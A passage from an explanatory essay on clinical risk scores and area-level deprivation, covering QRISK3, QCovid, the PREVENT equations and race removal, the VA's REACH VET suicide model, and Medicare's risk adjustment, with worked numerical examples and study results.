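In a hypothetical example, a score correctly labels 200 of every 1,000 people in a poor area as high risk and 100 of every 1,000 in a rich one. If 50% of the high-risk people in the poor area take a statin and 80% of those in the rich area do, then 100 per 1,000 are treated in the poor area and 80 per 1,000 in the rich one. The poor area has twice the need but only 1.25 times the treatment. Leaving deprivation out of the score would widen the gap, since fewer people in the poor area would qualify. Deprivation is therefore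 worth including, but a health system also has to invite people, see them and help them keep taking the drug. The evidence in the NICE paper is too old to show whether QRISK has narrowed the gap in treatment.

### The New Zealand and Australian scores

New Zealand's 2018 equations, which predict risk over five years, also use the patient's address to measure deprivation. They sort patients into five groups, and the estimated hazard rises by about 11% for women and 8% for men with each step towards more deprivation. A woman in the most deprived group has about 1.54 times the estimated hazard of an otherwise identical woman in the least deprived group. The effect is also larger for women in QRISK3.

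Australia adapted the New Zealand equations for its 2023 calculator, which uses the patient's postcode. An Australian postcode can cover tens of thousands of people, so it is more likely than an English output area to mix rich and poor households. New Zealand's equations include ethnicity, while Australian doctors consider First Nations identity separately, after calculating the score.

### QCovid and the cost of missing data

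The research group behind QRISK also built QCovid, which estimates the risk of dying from COVID-19 or going to hospital with it. Like QRISK3, it uses the Townsend score and ethnicity alongside age, weight and existing illnesses. In February 2021 the English health service ran QCovid on patients' records and added up to 1.7 million people to the roughly 2.3 million already on the shielding list, which was for people advised to stay at home as much as possible. About 820,000 of the people added were under 70 and were given higher priority for a vaccine.

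Many records had no weight or ethnicity. QRISK3 treats a missing ethnicity as white, which can hide a high risk. For QCovid, the health service instead filled gaps in the data with values that assumed a higher risk. This made it less likely to miss someone vulnerable, but it also put some people on the list because their GP records were incomplete.

Suppose the cut-off for a shielding letter is ten times the risk of a healthy person of the same age and sex. A young woman has an illness that multiplies her risk by 4, and her neighbourhood's deprivation multiplies it by a further 1.2, giving 4.8. If her record lacks both weight and ethnicity, and the default values multiply the risk by 1.5 and 2, the result is 14.4 and she receives a letter. Recording her actual weight and ethnicity might lower the result to 4.8.

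The two defaults also have different consequences. An overestimate in QRISK3 leads to a conversation about a statin, but an overestimate in QCovid could lead to a healthy person being advised to avoid work and family for weeks. It could also get that person vaccinated earlier, which meant a later dose for someone else. Doctors could take people off the list after reviewing their records, but this added work for practices during a vaccination campaign. People whose records were incomplete because they rarely saw a doctor were probably also the hardest to reach with a correction.

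## PREVENT: a ZIP-code deprivation score after race was removed

QRISK3 uses both a patient's ethnicity and the deprivation of their neighbourhood. The standard American score used race but had no measure of social conditions. In 2023 the American Heart Association published an alternative, PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events), which leaves race out and lets doctors add the patient's ZIP code. Researchers disagree about whether a ZIP code can make up for the information lost by removing race.

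### From two races to an optional ZIP code

From 2013, American doctors used the Pooled Cohort Equations to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The equations had separate versions for Black women, White women, Black men and White men, and doctors generally used the White versions for everyone else. In the example published with the equations, a healthy 55-year-old man had an estimated risk of 5.3% if he was White and 6.1% if he was Black. For a woman with the same measurements, the figures were 2.1% and 3.0%.

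Critics argued that race is a social category and that using it in medical formulas could entrench racism. The old equations also tended to overestimate risk. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues built the replacement from 25 data sets covering 3,281,919 people (*Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, 2024). The base version has separate equations for women and men and uses age, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, kidney function and current medicines. Doctors can add a blood sugar measure, a urine protein test and a ZIP code.

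PREVENT uses the ZIP code to look up the Social Deprivation Index, an American measure of area deprivation. The index covers seven subjects: poverty, education, employment, home ownership, overcrowding, single-parent households and access to a car (Downie, Joo and colleagues, 2026, *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*). *Prep data for use*, a script from a software package that calculates PREVENT, converts each ZIP area's national percentile in a 2015–2019 file to a decile from 1 (least deprived) to 10 (most). ZIP areas hold about 10,000 people on average, while the areas that QRISK3 uses hold about 125 households, so the risk of the ecological fallacy is greater with ZIP areas.

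### What a ZIP code does to one patient's score

Curtis, an invented patient, is a 55-year-old smoker with a systolic blood pressure of 130. He has no diabetes and takes no medicines. His HDL cholesterol is 1.3 mmol/L, his other cholesterol is 3.5 mmol/L and his kidney filtration rate is 90. The developers centred the equations on these values, so only three terms remain in the version with the deprivation index, whose coefficients MDCalc, a medical calculator website, publishes:

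log(p / (1 − p)) = −3.160 + 0.376 (smoker) + deprivation term

The result, p, is Curtis's ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke or heart failure. The table shows the deprivation term and the risk for him and for a woman with the same measurements.

| Index decile of ZIP code | Term, men | Curtis's risk | Term, women | Woman's risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 0 | 5.8% | 0 | 4.8% |
| 4–6 | 0.089 | 6.3% | 0.144 | 5.5% |
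| 7–10 | 0.292 | 7.6% | 0.242 | 6.0% |
| No index available | 0.151 | 6.7% | 0.189 | 5.7% |
| Base equation, no ZIP code entered | – | 7.0% | – | 5.9% |

Changing Curtis's ZIP code from a comfortable one to a poor one raises his predicted risk from 5.8% to 7.6%, above the 7.5% threshold for starting medication in the 2025 US blood pressure guideline. Under US definitions, hypertension begins at a systolic pressure of 130. For a man, living in a poor ZIP code adds about three-quarters as much to the total as smoking does.

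PREVENT applies the index in steps, so deciles 7 and 10 get the same term. But if Curtis's area moves from the 60th percentile to the 61st, his predicted risk rises from 6.3% to 7.6%. A revision of the census data could therefore change his treatment even if his health stayed the same.

Entering the ZIP code can also lower a score. Without it, the base equation gives Curtis 7.0%. The index subtracts 1.2 points if he lives in a well-off area and adds 0.6 if he lives in a poor one. A doctor who skips the optional field leaves the poorer patient just below the threshold. R Project's *estimate risk*, the manual for a PREVENT software package, notes that some ZIP codes have no index. The equations have a separate term for missing data, so they don't treat these patients as well off.

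The deprivation score has little effect on most patients' predicted risk. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), going from deprivation decile 1 to decile 10 raises an otherwise average 50-year-old woman's risk from 1.6% to 2.0%, and a man's from 2.5% to 3.3%. Changing the woman's kidney function across its full range moves her risk from 1.7% to 13.8%.

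### What the 2026 guideline recommends

Statin decisions use a different PREVENT equation, which predicts heart attack and stroke but not heart failure. Cardiology societies adopted it in the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, which replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline in March 2026. In a guide for doctors, Khan and Eaton describe this equation as the first step in assessing risk and the replacement for the Pooled Cohort Equations.

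Under the guideline, a ten-year risk below 3% is low, 3% to under 5% is borderline, 5% to under 10% is intermediate, and 10% or more is high. The old threshold for a statin was generally 7.5%. The new cut-offs are lower because PREVENT's estimates are about 40–50% lower than the old ones, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, a pocket version of the guideline.

The Guideline Central summary states that the ZIP code may improve a prediction but that doctors can calculate a risk without it. Two clinics following the same guideline can therefore give the same patient different scores, depending on whether their software fills in the ZIP code.

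The guideline also considers 30-year risk, which greatly widens eligibility. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports an estimate that nearly 25 million more American adults qualify than before, mostly middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk and a raised 30-year risk. Another analysis of national survey data separated the guideline's strongest recommendations from its weaker ones. It estimated that 3.0 million fewer adults would get a statin recommendation under the strongest alone, with larger reductions among Black adults, but that 20.8 million more would get one if the weaker ones were included. The effect on Black patients therefore depends partly on how many doctors act on a weaker recommendation.

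### The statin study in Nashville

Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, tested the change before the new guideline came out. They used records from adults who visited primary care clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2023. They excluded people who already had a clear reason to take a statin, a reason to avoid one, or missing data. This left 50,123 patients aged 40 to 75, of whom 81.4% were White and 11.0% were Black. They calculated both scores for each patient and used the deprivation index for 99.6% of them.

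The average ten-year risk fell from 7.5% under the old equations to 3.6% under PREVENT. For Black patients it fell from 8.5% to 3.8%, and for White patients from 7.5% to 3.6%. Black patients had the largest relative fall of any racial group, but the difference was small (about 54%, compared with 52% for White patients).

Small differences in average risk can produce large differences in eligibility. Among the 36,430 patients not already taking a statin, the number above the 7.5% threshold fell 78.2%, from 9,541 with the old equations to 2,079 with PREVENT. For Black patients the drop was 81.2%. With the PREVENT threshold lowered to 3%, eligibility was 27.5% higher overall than with the old equations at 7.5%. It was 32.7% higher for White patients but 4.7% lower for Black patients.

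A lower threshold can widen the gap. Suppose a Black man and a White man have identical measurements, and the old equations gave them 8% and 7%, so only the Black man qualified for a statin. PREVENT gives both the same score. If that score is 3.3%, the White man now qualifies too. If it is 2.8%, neither man qualifies. Among patients near the threshold, removing race from the calculation tends to add recommendations for White patients and remove them for Black patients, wherever the threshold is set.

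Wright and colleagues also found that adding the deprivation index lowered scores only in non-Black patients. They see this as a partial remedy because it narrowed the gap between Black patients and others. But lowering other patients' scores does not make more Black patients eligible for statins. The index probably had this effect because many non-Black patients lived in well-off ZIP codes, where it subtracts from the base score, while increases and decreases roughly cancelled out among Black patients. The study does not report patients' ZIP codes by race, so this explanation is untested.

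The study compared two scores but did not follow patients to see who had a heart attack, so it cannot show whether PREVENT's lower scores are right. A Black patient who lost a recommendation may have been at low risk all along, since the old equations overestimated risk.

### Tests by racial and ethnic group

PREVENT generally predicts better than the old equations. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that it had better ranking accuracy and calibration for deaths in a nationally representative sample. Results for particular groups are more mixed.

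Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested the equations without the index on 361,778 patients of Sutter Health, a California health system. They sorted each group into tenths of predicted risk and fitted a line through the observed risks. A slope above 1 means observed risk was higher than predicted, and a slope below 1 means it was lower.

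| Group | Patients | AUC, heart attack and stroke | Slope, heart attack and stroke | Slope, including heart failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 12,134 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| White | 193,337 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| Hispanic | 40,897 | 0.78 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Asian, all | 81,424 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Asian Indian | 25,182 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Chinese | 24,313 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
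| Filipino | 11,539 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

For heart attack and stroke, the outcome that guides statin use, PREVENT underestimated risk most in Black patients. When heart failure was included, it underestimated risk about equally in Black and White patients. It overestimated risk in Chinese and Filipino patients but not in Asian Indian patients, so a single "Asian" input would have hidden much of the error. The researchers excluded 339,715 people who were missing at least one required measurement and who may differ from the people studied.

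Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California for up to ten years in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*. After adjustment for age and sex, the yearly rate of cardiovascular events per 1,000 people was 2.55 among Korean members, 4.09 among Filipino members, and 5.97 among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander members. The equations performed well overall but unevenly between Asian groups.

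This study also tested the full equations, which include the deprivation index. Adding all three optional inputs raised a measure similar to AUC from 0.764 to 0.767 for White members. The researchers matched home addresses to census tracts and ranked people into deciles within the study population. The PREVENT developers used ZIP codes, so the test does not show exactly how the index would perform in a clinic.

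PREVENT's largest error for Black patients appeared in a study of young adults, where it predicted 0.54 times as many events as occurred among non-Hispanic Black participants (an observed-to-expected ratio of about 1.85). In other groups, it predicted between 0.96 and 1.07 times the observed number. Adding the deprivation index improved neither accuracy nor fairness. Few people in their thirties have a ten-year risk near a treatment threshold, so the error may change few prescriptions at that age. It would matter more if the 30-year equations, which now influence statin decisions, had the same error.

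Downie and colleagues studied 1,998 Baltimore adults aged 30 to 64, of whom 56% were Black and 39% had incomes below 125% of the federal poverty line. Over ten years, 55 died of cardiovascular disease. PREVENT's AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the old equations, and it was almost the same for Black (0.77) and White (0.76) participants. The study had too little data on non-fatal illness to check calibration, so it cannot show whether PREVENT underestimated Black participants' risk.

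The Baltimore study had no ZIP codes, so it could not test the index and used each person's own poverty, education, home ownership and employment. Only unemployment still predicted death after accounting for the PREVENT score, with unemployed participants dying at 3.39 times the rate of employed participants. Adding unemployment to the score raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly half of the unemployed participants said they were out of work because of disability or poor health, so unemployment may partly have measured illness.

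Risk equations can perform poorly in one group because their weights do not suit those patients or because they lack relevant information. Researchers at Duke University designed a study that can separate these two causes. They used the records of 554,675 American adults to compare the original equations with two retrained versions, one with social predictors and one without. If retraining without social predictors removes a group's error, the original weights were the cause. If only the version with social predictors removes it, the equations lacked information that those predictors supply.

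### The dispute over race and place

Those who favour leaving race out argue that it affects heart disease mainly through living conditions, such as poverty, poor housing and worse medical care, and that a model should measure those conditions directly. In their view, using race treats a Black surgeon and an unemployed Black man as equally exposed to these conditions, and may lead doctors to think that the difference in risk is biological. A deprivation index at least measures something that governments can change. Downie and colleagues cite a test in another cohort of Black and White adults, in which versions of the old equations without race performed about as well as the originals.

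This argument is weakened by how little the index adds to the prediction. In the original development study, adding all three optional inputs raised ranking accuracy by only 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men. The index also did not correct the underestimate in young Black adults. One reason may be that blood pressure, diabetes and smoking already reflect much of the effect of poverty. Another possible reason is that a ZIP code records where someone lives now and does not capture childhood poverty or how doctors have treated them.

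Supporters of keeping race point to these gaps. Wright and colleagues note that in one long-running study, adjusting for socioeconomic status reduced but did not eliminate the difference in death rates between Black and White participants. If race carries information that the index misses, removing race will lower the risk estimates for Black patients who are at higher risk. Wright and colleagues add that Black patients who qualify for statins are already less likely to take them.

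Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, acted on this view and included Black race in their model. They studied 6,940 patients of the University of Pennsylvania's health system, of whom 59.2% were Black. Within three years, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had heart disease, a stroke or heart failure. They reject the ZIP code as a substitute for race because an area's average may not describe the individuals who live there (the ecological fallacy). They estimate that leaving race out would lower the predicted risk of a typical Black patient by about three percentage points.

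Their own figures give this argument only modest support. Before adjustment, the odds of an event were about 2.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. After adjustment for age, smoking, blood pressure, type of drug and other inputs, the odds for Black patients were 1.11 times those of everyone else, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.27, which includes no difference. The other inputs therefore explained most of the gap.

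The three-point estimate also assumes that nothing else in the model changes when race is dropped. A developer would normally refit the model, which would raise the other terms to match the average risk of all patients. Most of these patients are Black, so a rough calculation from the published coefficient suggests that a typical Black patient's predicted risk would then fall by about one point. White patients' risk would be overestimated by a similar amount. The study did not test a deprivation index, so it does not show that one would do worse than race.

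The GUIDE statement, which a 14-member expert panel published in 2024, sets out the trade-offs in choosing between models with and without race. The panel agreed that race is a social construct, but also that an input can be useful for prediction without causing the outcome. It distinguished decisions that doctor and patient make together from rationing, where one person's gain is another's loss. It also identified a conflict between two ideas of equal treatment, one that forbids sorting people by race and one that forbids practices that leave a disadvantaged group worse off.

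Statins mostly belong to the first category in the panel's distinction, because prescribing them to one patient does not leave less for another. The main concern is therefore whether each patient's risk estimate is correct. If race improves the estimate for Black patients even after a model includes the best available social data, leaving it out causes medical harm. If the improvement is as uncertain as in the Pennsylvania cohort, the harm from treating race as a medical fact may outweigh it. Any legal limits on using race also apply. Recalibrating PREVENT on local patients might reduce some errors without adding race, and Wright and colleagues cite a study in which local recalibration improved calibration.

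### How a race-free model can still separate racial groups

PREVENT gives a Black patient and a White patient the same score if all their inputs match, but Black and White patients often live in different ZIP codes. For example, a segregated city might have 100 Black men and 100 White men who all have Curtis's measurements.

| ZIP code decile | Risk | Black men | White men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
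| 1–3 | 5.8% | 20 | 50 |
| 4–6 | 6.3% | 20 | 25 |
| 7–10 | 7.6% | 60 | 25 |

Without ZIP codes, every man scores 7.0% and none reaches the 7.5% threshold for blood pressure medication. With ZIP codes, 60 Black men and 25 White men reach it. More than twice as many Black men as White men therefore qualify for treatment, even though race is not an input to the model. If men in poor areas really have the higher risk, this difference helps them by directing treatment to people who need it.

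The ZIP code could make predictions less accurate for the 20 Black men in well-off areas. Suppose their true risk is also 7.6%, because of earlier poverty or worse medical care that their current address does not reflect. The base equation would then underestimate their risk by 0.6 percentage points, and adding the ZIP code would increase the error to 1.8 points.

An accurate score can also cause harm, depending on how it is used, as it would have in Chicago's discharge model. Suppose a hospital had too few places for a heart operation and gave priority to patients with the lowest predicted risk of later illness. The deprivation term that helped 60 Black men and 25 White men get medication would then lower the same men's priority for the operation.

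## Region and area data in the US veterans' suicide model

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs removed race and ethnicity from REACH VET, a model that predicts suicide, and added data about where patients live. PREVENT's developers had already made a similar exchange, but with the opposite racial pattern. In the first version of REACH VET, being a White man raised a patient's score, so removing race should move some White veterans down the risk ranking unless the area data offset the change.

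### How the monthly list works

REACH VET stands for Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment. Once a month since 2017, software has scored everyone who used the Department of Veterans Affairs' health service in the previous two years. GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the program uses the scores. The software ranks the patients at each medical facility and flags the top 0.1%, which came to between 16 and 46 people at each of seven facilities in June 2021. A coordinator finds a clinician for each flagged veteran, and the clinician checks the record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments, and contacts the veteran to offer more help. Clinicians don't have to repeat the contact if the veteran is flagged again, and 72% of the flags up to June 2021 were repeats.

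The first version of REACH VET was a logistic regression with 61 predictors that estimated a patient's chance of suicide in the next 30 days. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recalculated its scores for five months of 2018 in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*. In an average month, 179 of the 6.3 million patients died by suicide, and only 3.4 of them were among the 6,276 people flagged. This means 0.054% of flagged patients died by suicide within 30 days, and 98.1% of suicides happened outside the flagged group. Flagged patients were still about 19 times as likely as other patients to die by suicide. Because suicide is so rare, the rate in a flagged group of that size would have been only 2.9% even if it had included every patient who died by suicide.

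Many veterans never receive a score. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that 49.6% of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had used neither VA's health care nor its benefits service. A veteran who lives hours from the nearest clinic and stops going drops out of the model's data after two years.

### A region input that could hardly change the list

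GAO lists the model's 61 predictors. Twenty describe when and how often a patient used care, 14 are diagnoses, 14 are medicines, and one records homelessness. Three more combine two traits, such as being divorced and male. The remaining nine are personal details, including "region", "race" and "race/ethnicity". None of the predictors is a rurality code, deprivation score or ZIP code. The list does not include weights, so it does not show how much region or race changed a score.

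Region could hardly have changed who got a call, whatever its weight. GAO does not define "region", but it probably means a broad part of the country, such as the West. Suppose living in the West adds 0.2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 1.22. Two patients at the same western hospital with risks of 60 and 50 per 100,000 would move to about 73 and 61. Their order would stay the same, and so would the list, because each hospital flags its own top 0.1%. Region could change the list only at a hospital with patients from two regions. Race varies among patients of the same hospital, so its weight could change their order.

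Geography had more influence through the cut-off, which REACH VET applies separately at each hospital. Suppose a mountain hospital and a coastal hospital each treat 50,000 patients, and 70 of the 100 highest scores belong to mountain patients. A single national cut-off would flag 70 mountain patients and 30 coastal patients. REACH VET flags 50 at each hospital, so 20 mountain patients get no call despite scoring higher than 20 coastal patients who do. This is the equal allocation that the Chicago researchers discussed, applied to hospitals instead of patient groups. It spreads the work evenly, which matters because some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to reach veterans who did not respond. But it gives no extra outreach to places with more suicides.

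### The criticism over White men and women

In May 2024 the non-profit newsroom The Fuller Project published an investigation of the model's first version, *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (The Markup, 2024). It reported that the model gave preference to divorced and widowed men but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among female veterans. The suicide rate among female veterans rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, about four times the rise among male veterans.

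Matthew Miller, the department's director of suicide prevention, replied that the developers had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables but excluded it because it was not among the strongest predictors. He said that divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women. Another official argued in Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* that the model prioritises only people at the highest risk, but acknowledged that being male "does have a positive value".

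Even if Miller's explanation is correct, the model may serve women badly. By The Markup's figures, women make up about 9% of the department's patients, and about 1 in 3 women and 1 in 50 men report military sexual trauma. Among 100,000 patients, that is 3,000 women and 1,820 men, or less than 5% of the total. The developers' method removes inputs that add little to predictions across all patients, so it could drop military sexual trauma even if it matters a great deal for those 3,000 women. By these figures, more than a third of the patients with this history are men, so the omission affects them too.

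The department declined to give The Fuller Project data on flagged veterans, but its own researchers had published some. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, reported that women were 7.0% of the people flagged between March 2017 and December 2018. That is a little below their share of patients, but it doesn't prove that the model underestimated women's risk, because male veterans have a higher suicide rate. An observed-to-expected ratio for women would show whether it did, but neither the evaluation nor the officials' replies included one.

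### Places that are both dangerous and mostly White

Suicide rates are higher in rural and high-altitude areas and in places where many people own guns. The Mountain West has a higher rate than the rest of the United States, and this holds across age groups, sexes and races. Many of these places also have mostly White populations, so an input such as altitude or gun ownership could raise White veterans' scores even if the developers remove race as an input.

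An input that correlates with race may also reflect a real danger, such as a gun in the house, which makes a suicide attempt more likely to be fatal, or a long drive to a therapist, which can delay help. Developers would lose this information if they rejected every such input, but they might be using proxies for race if they kept every input that predicts suicide. The correlation with race also varies by place. Parts of the high-altitude West belong to Native American reservations such as the Navajo Nation, so altitude is not a simple proxy for being White.

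In *Influence of contextual factors on death by suicide*, Shiner, Peltzman and colleagues studied 12.7 million people who used Department of Veterans Affairs health care between 2003 and 2017. They used home addresses to look up deprivation by ZIP code; altitude, sunlight and community health by county; and gun ownership by state. Almost all of these factors were linked to suicide in both rural and urban areas, even after adjusting for personal characteristics. But none of the links was strong, and models built from these factors had an accuracy of 0.51 among rural veterans and 0.53 among urban ones, barely better than guessing.

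A factor can matter for a population and still be of little use in predicting one person's risk. Suppose half of veterans live in places where the odds of suicide are 1.5 times as high as elsewhere, and the overall rate is 34 per 100,000 a year, as it was among the department's patients in 2018. The rates would then be about 41 in the high-risk half and 27 in the other. Among a million veterans, the high-risk half would have 68 more deaths a year than the other half, which is a good reason to put more services there. Yet a model with place as its only input would have an AUC of only 0.55, because 60% of those who died would have lived in the high-risk half, compared with 50% of everyone else.

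Information about the individual patient would usually be better than a state average. The department already has a separate tool that identifies veterans with both gun access and an active opioid use disorder, so it has data on gun access for at least some patients.

Area data might still help when combined with clinical records. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* combined the two for veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals, linking small-area data to their home addresses. Its models had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.82 for suicide within periods from one week to six months. These AUCs are for all the inputs together, so they don't show how much the area data added.

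### What changed in version 2.0

The department began using version 2.0 in June 2025, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by McCarthy, one of its researchers. The Military.com article *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that the new version leaves out race and ethnicity and includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence.

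A 2026 paper in *BMJ Mental Health* describes the new model. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, the developers combined several models into an ensemble, using records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 clinical, demographic and area-level predictors. The summary reports better identification of cases and "equitable performance across demographic groups", but it does not name the area-level predictors or give figures for accuracy or for any group.

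A model could perform equally well across race and sex but still perform differently in towns and remote areas. In 2022 GAO listed the department's current and proposed studies of bias in REACH VET. The studies covered age, sex, race and ethnicity, but none was listed as covering rurality.

Place can affect the list more in version 2.0 than in the first version. Two patients of the same hospital can live in different counties or ZIP codes, so county or ZIP code data can change how they rank against each other. An ensemble can also learn effects of place that apply only to some people, for example that altitude raises the risk of older men who live alone. A state-level input would still have little effect within most hospitals unless the model combined it with personal details in this way.

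### Would removing race change who gets a call?

Race could still influence the scores through other inputs, as involvement with the criminal justice system did in the first version, which had no input for it. According to Harris and colleagues, veterans in the department's justice programmes were 0.8% of patients but 11.8% of the people flagged. Inputs such as homelessness and drug problems probably identified them, which was helpful because these veterans have a very high suicide rate. Predictions did not improve when Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) added an indicator of justice involvement in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

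Area data could carry information about race in the same way. In an invented example, one hospital serves a mountain district where 90% of veterans are White and a city district where 50% are. A model that uses place but not race predicts 38 suicides per 100,000 in the mountains and 30 in the city. The table compares these predictions with two possible sets of actual rates.

| Veterans | Predicted | Actual, if risk differs only by race | Ratio | Actual, if risk differs only by place | Ratio |
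| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain, White | 38 | 40 | 1.05 | 38 | 1.00 |
| Mountain, other | 38 | 20 | 0.53 | 38 | 1.00 |
| City, White | 30 | 40 | 1.33 | 30 | 1.00 |
| City, other | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 30 | 1.00 |

In both cases, each district has the same total, so the model learns the same predictions. If the difference in risk comes from place, the predictions are right for everyone. If it comes from race, perhaps because race reflects differences in gun ownership or isolation that the records lack, the model overestimates the risk of minority veterans in the mountains and underestimates that of White veterans in the city. Checking calibration by race or by district alone would not locate the error, so the department would have to calculate the ratio for each race within each district.

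To find out how race and area data affect who gets a call, the department could train four versions of the model, using both, race alone, area data alone, and neither. It could then run all four on the same month's records, apply each hospital's cut-off and compare the lists of patients selected. If the list from area data alone had nearly the same racial mix as the list from both, while the list from neither had a different mix, then area data would have largely replaced race.

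Comparing the names on the lists would show which veterans gain or lose a call, but the department needs data on deaths to judge which list is better. At the 2018 rate, only about 41 flagged patients a year die by suicide within 30 days of a monthly list, so a group that makes up 5% of them would have about two deaths. Across all patients there are about 2,150 suicides a year, so a group with 5% of patients and average risk would have about 107, with chance variation from roughly 87 to 128. The check should therefore cover everyone the model scores.

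Suicide attempts are more common than suicide deaths but are a less reliable label for comparing places, because the department's records may miss attempts treated at rural hospitals outside its system. According to McCarthy's presentation, reports from the department's facilities identify only about one in three suicides among veterans in its care, but national death records avoid that problem.

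### What the outreach achieved

The model flags people at a bad time, so many improve afterwards without extra help. To separate this recovery from the programme's effect, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues compared the change in flagged patients with the change in patients just below the cut-off, then subtracted the same difference measured in 2014–2015, before the programme began.

In the six months after identification, psychiatric hospital admissions per person fell by 0.77 among flagged patients and by 0.55 among those just below the cut-off, a difference of 0.22. The difference between the same two groups was already 0.16 before the programme, so only the remaining 0.06 (0.08 after adjustment for age and sex) can be due to the programme.

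Flagged patients also completed 0.31 more outpatient appointments each and had slightly fewer days with an emergency visit. Among people without a recent safety plan (a written list of ways to cope in a crisis), the chance of getting one rose by about eight percentage points. The study reports a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt after adjustment for age and sex. The unadjusted reduction was two percentage points, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

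Deaths by suicide did not fall measurably. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients (0.28%) had died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) in the earlier comparison group. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because it had about 150,000 observations and needed about 430,000 to detect a 10% reduction. A follow-up analysis described in McCarthy's later presentation also found no effect on deaths.

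The evaluation gives no results by region or rurality, so it does not show whether a call helps as much when the nearest therapist is hours away. By September 2021, clinicians had tried to reach 99% of flagged veterans, and 89% of those attempts succeeded. Officials at all seven facilities in GAO's review said most of the flagged veterans were already in care. The department has proposed directing outreach to high-risk patients who are losing contact with its services. That could help rural veterans who have stopped coming because of the distance, if they visited recently enough to have a score.

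## Medicare's risk score and rural patients

Medicare's risk score contains no ZIP code, rurality code or deprivation score, yet it underestimates how ill rural patients are. Dropping location was the simplest remedy in the Chicago case, but that remedy isn't available here because Medicare's score never used location.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, uses the score mainly to pay the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, which account for more than half of Medicare spending. Insurers receive a set payment for each member, and the score raises it for members who are likely to cost more, so that insurers have less reason to avoid them. CMS also uses the score to set spending targets for groups of doctors and hospitals and to compare the quality of their care.

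### From diagnoses to a payment

The risk score's official name is CMS-HCC, after its hierarchical condition categories, which are groups of related diagnoses. When several categories describe the same illness at different levels of severity, only the most serious one counts. Version 24, which most of the research on rural patients uses, has 86 categories.

Medicare's risk score comes from a linear regression that predicts Medicare's spending on a person in one year from their age, sex and diagnoses in the year before. CMS fits separate weights for groups such as people who also have Medicaid. It then scales the scores to average 1, so a person with a score of 1.3 is expected to cost 30% more than average.

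Suppose the weights for a 78-year-old woman are 0.45 for her age and sex, 0.30 for diabetes, 0.33 for heart failure and 0.34 for chronic lung disease. Her score is the sum, 1.42, and if her county's rate is $1,000 a month, her plan receives $1,420. If no doctor has recorded her lung disease, her score is 1.08 and the plan receives $1,080.

Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, rebuilt this regression with the records of 4.4 million people aged 65 and over. The rebuilt regression explained 12.7% of the variation in spending. In the sample, 42% of people had no diagnosis that counted towards the score. A farmer in that group with undiagnosed heart failure would get the same score as a healthy neighbour of the same age and sex.

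Location affects the payment through the county rate. According to CMS's *2027 Advance Notice*, the agency estimates each county's cost from past spending in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. It multiplies this cost by 115% in the quarter of counties with the lowest spending and by 95% in the quarter with the highest, subject to a cap. For example, a low-spending county with an estimated cost of $900 per person a month would get a rate of $1,035, and a high-spending county with an estimated cost of $1,300 would get $1,235. The formula halves the gap between these two counties, but the one with lower past spending still gets the lower rate.

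### When cost stands in for need

Label bias occurs when the label measures the true outcome differently in different groups. For example, a model trained on spending to find the sickest patients will score a group too low if that group gets less care for the same illness. Emergency visits in Alberta had a similar weakness as a measure of need.

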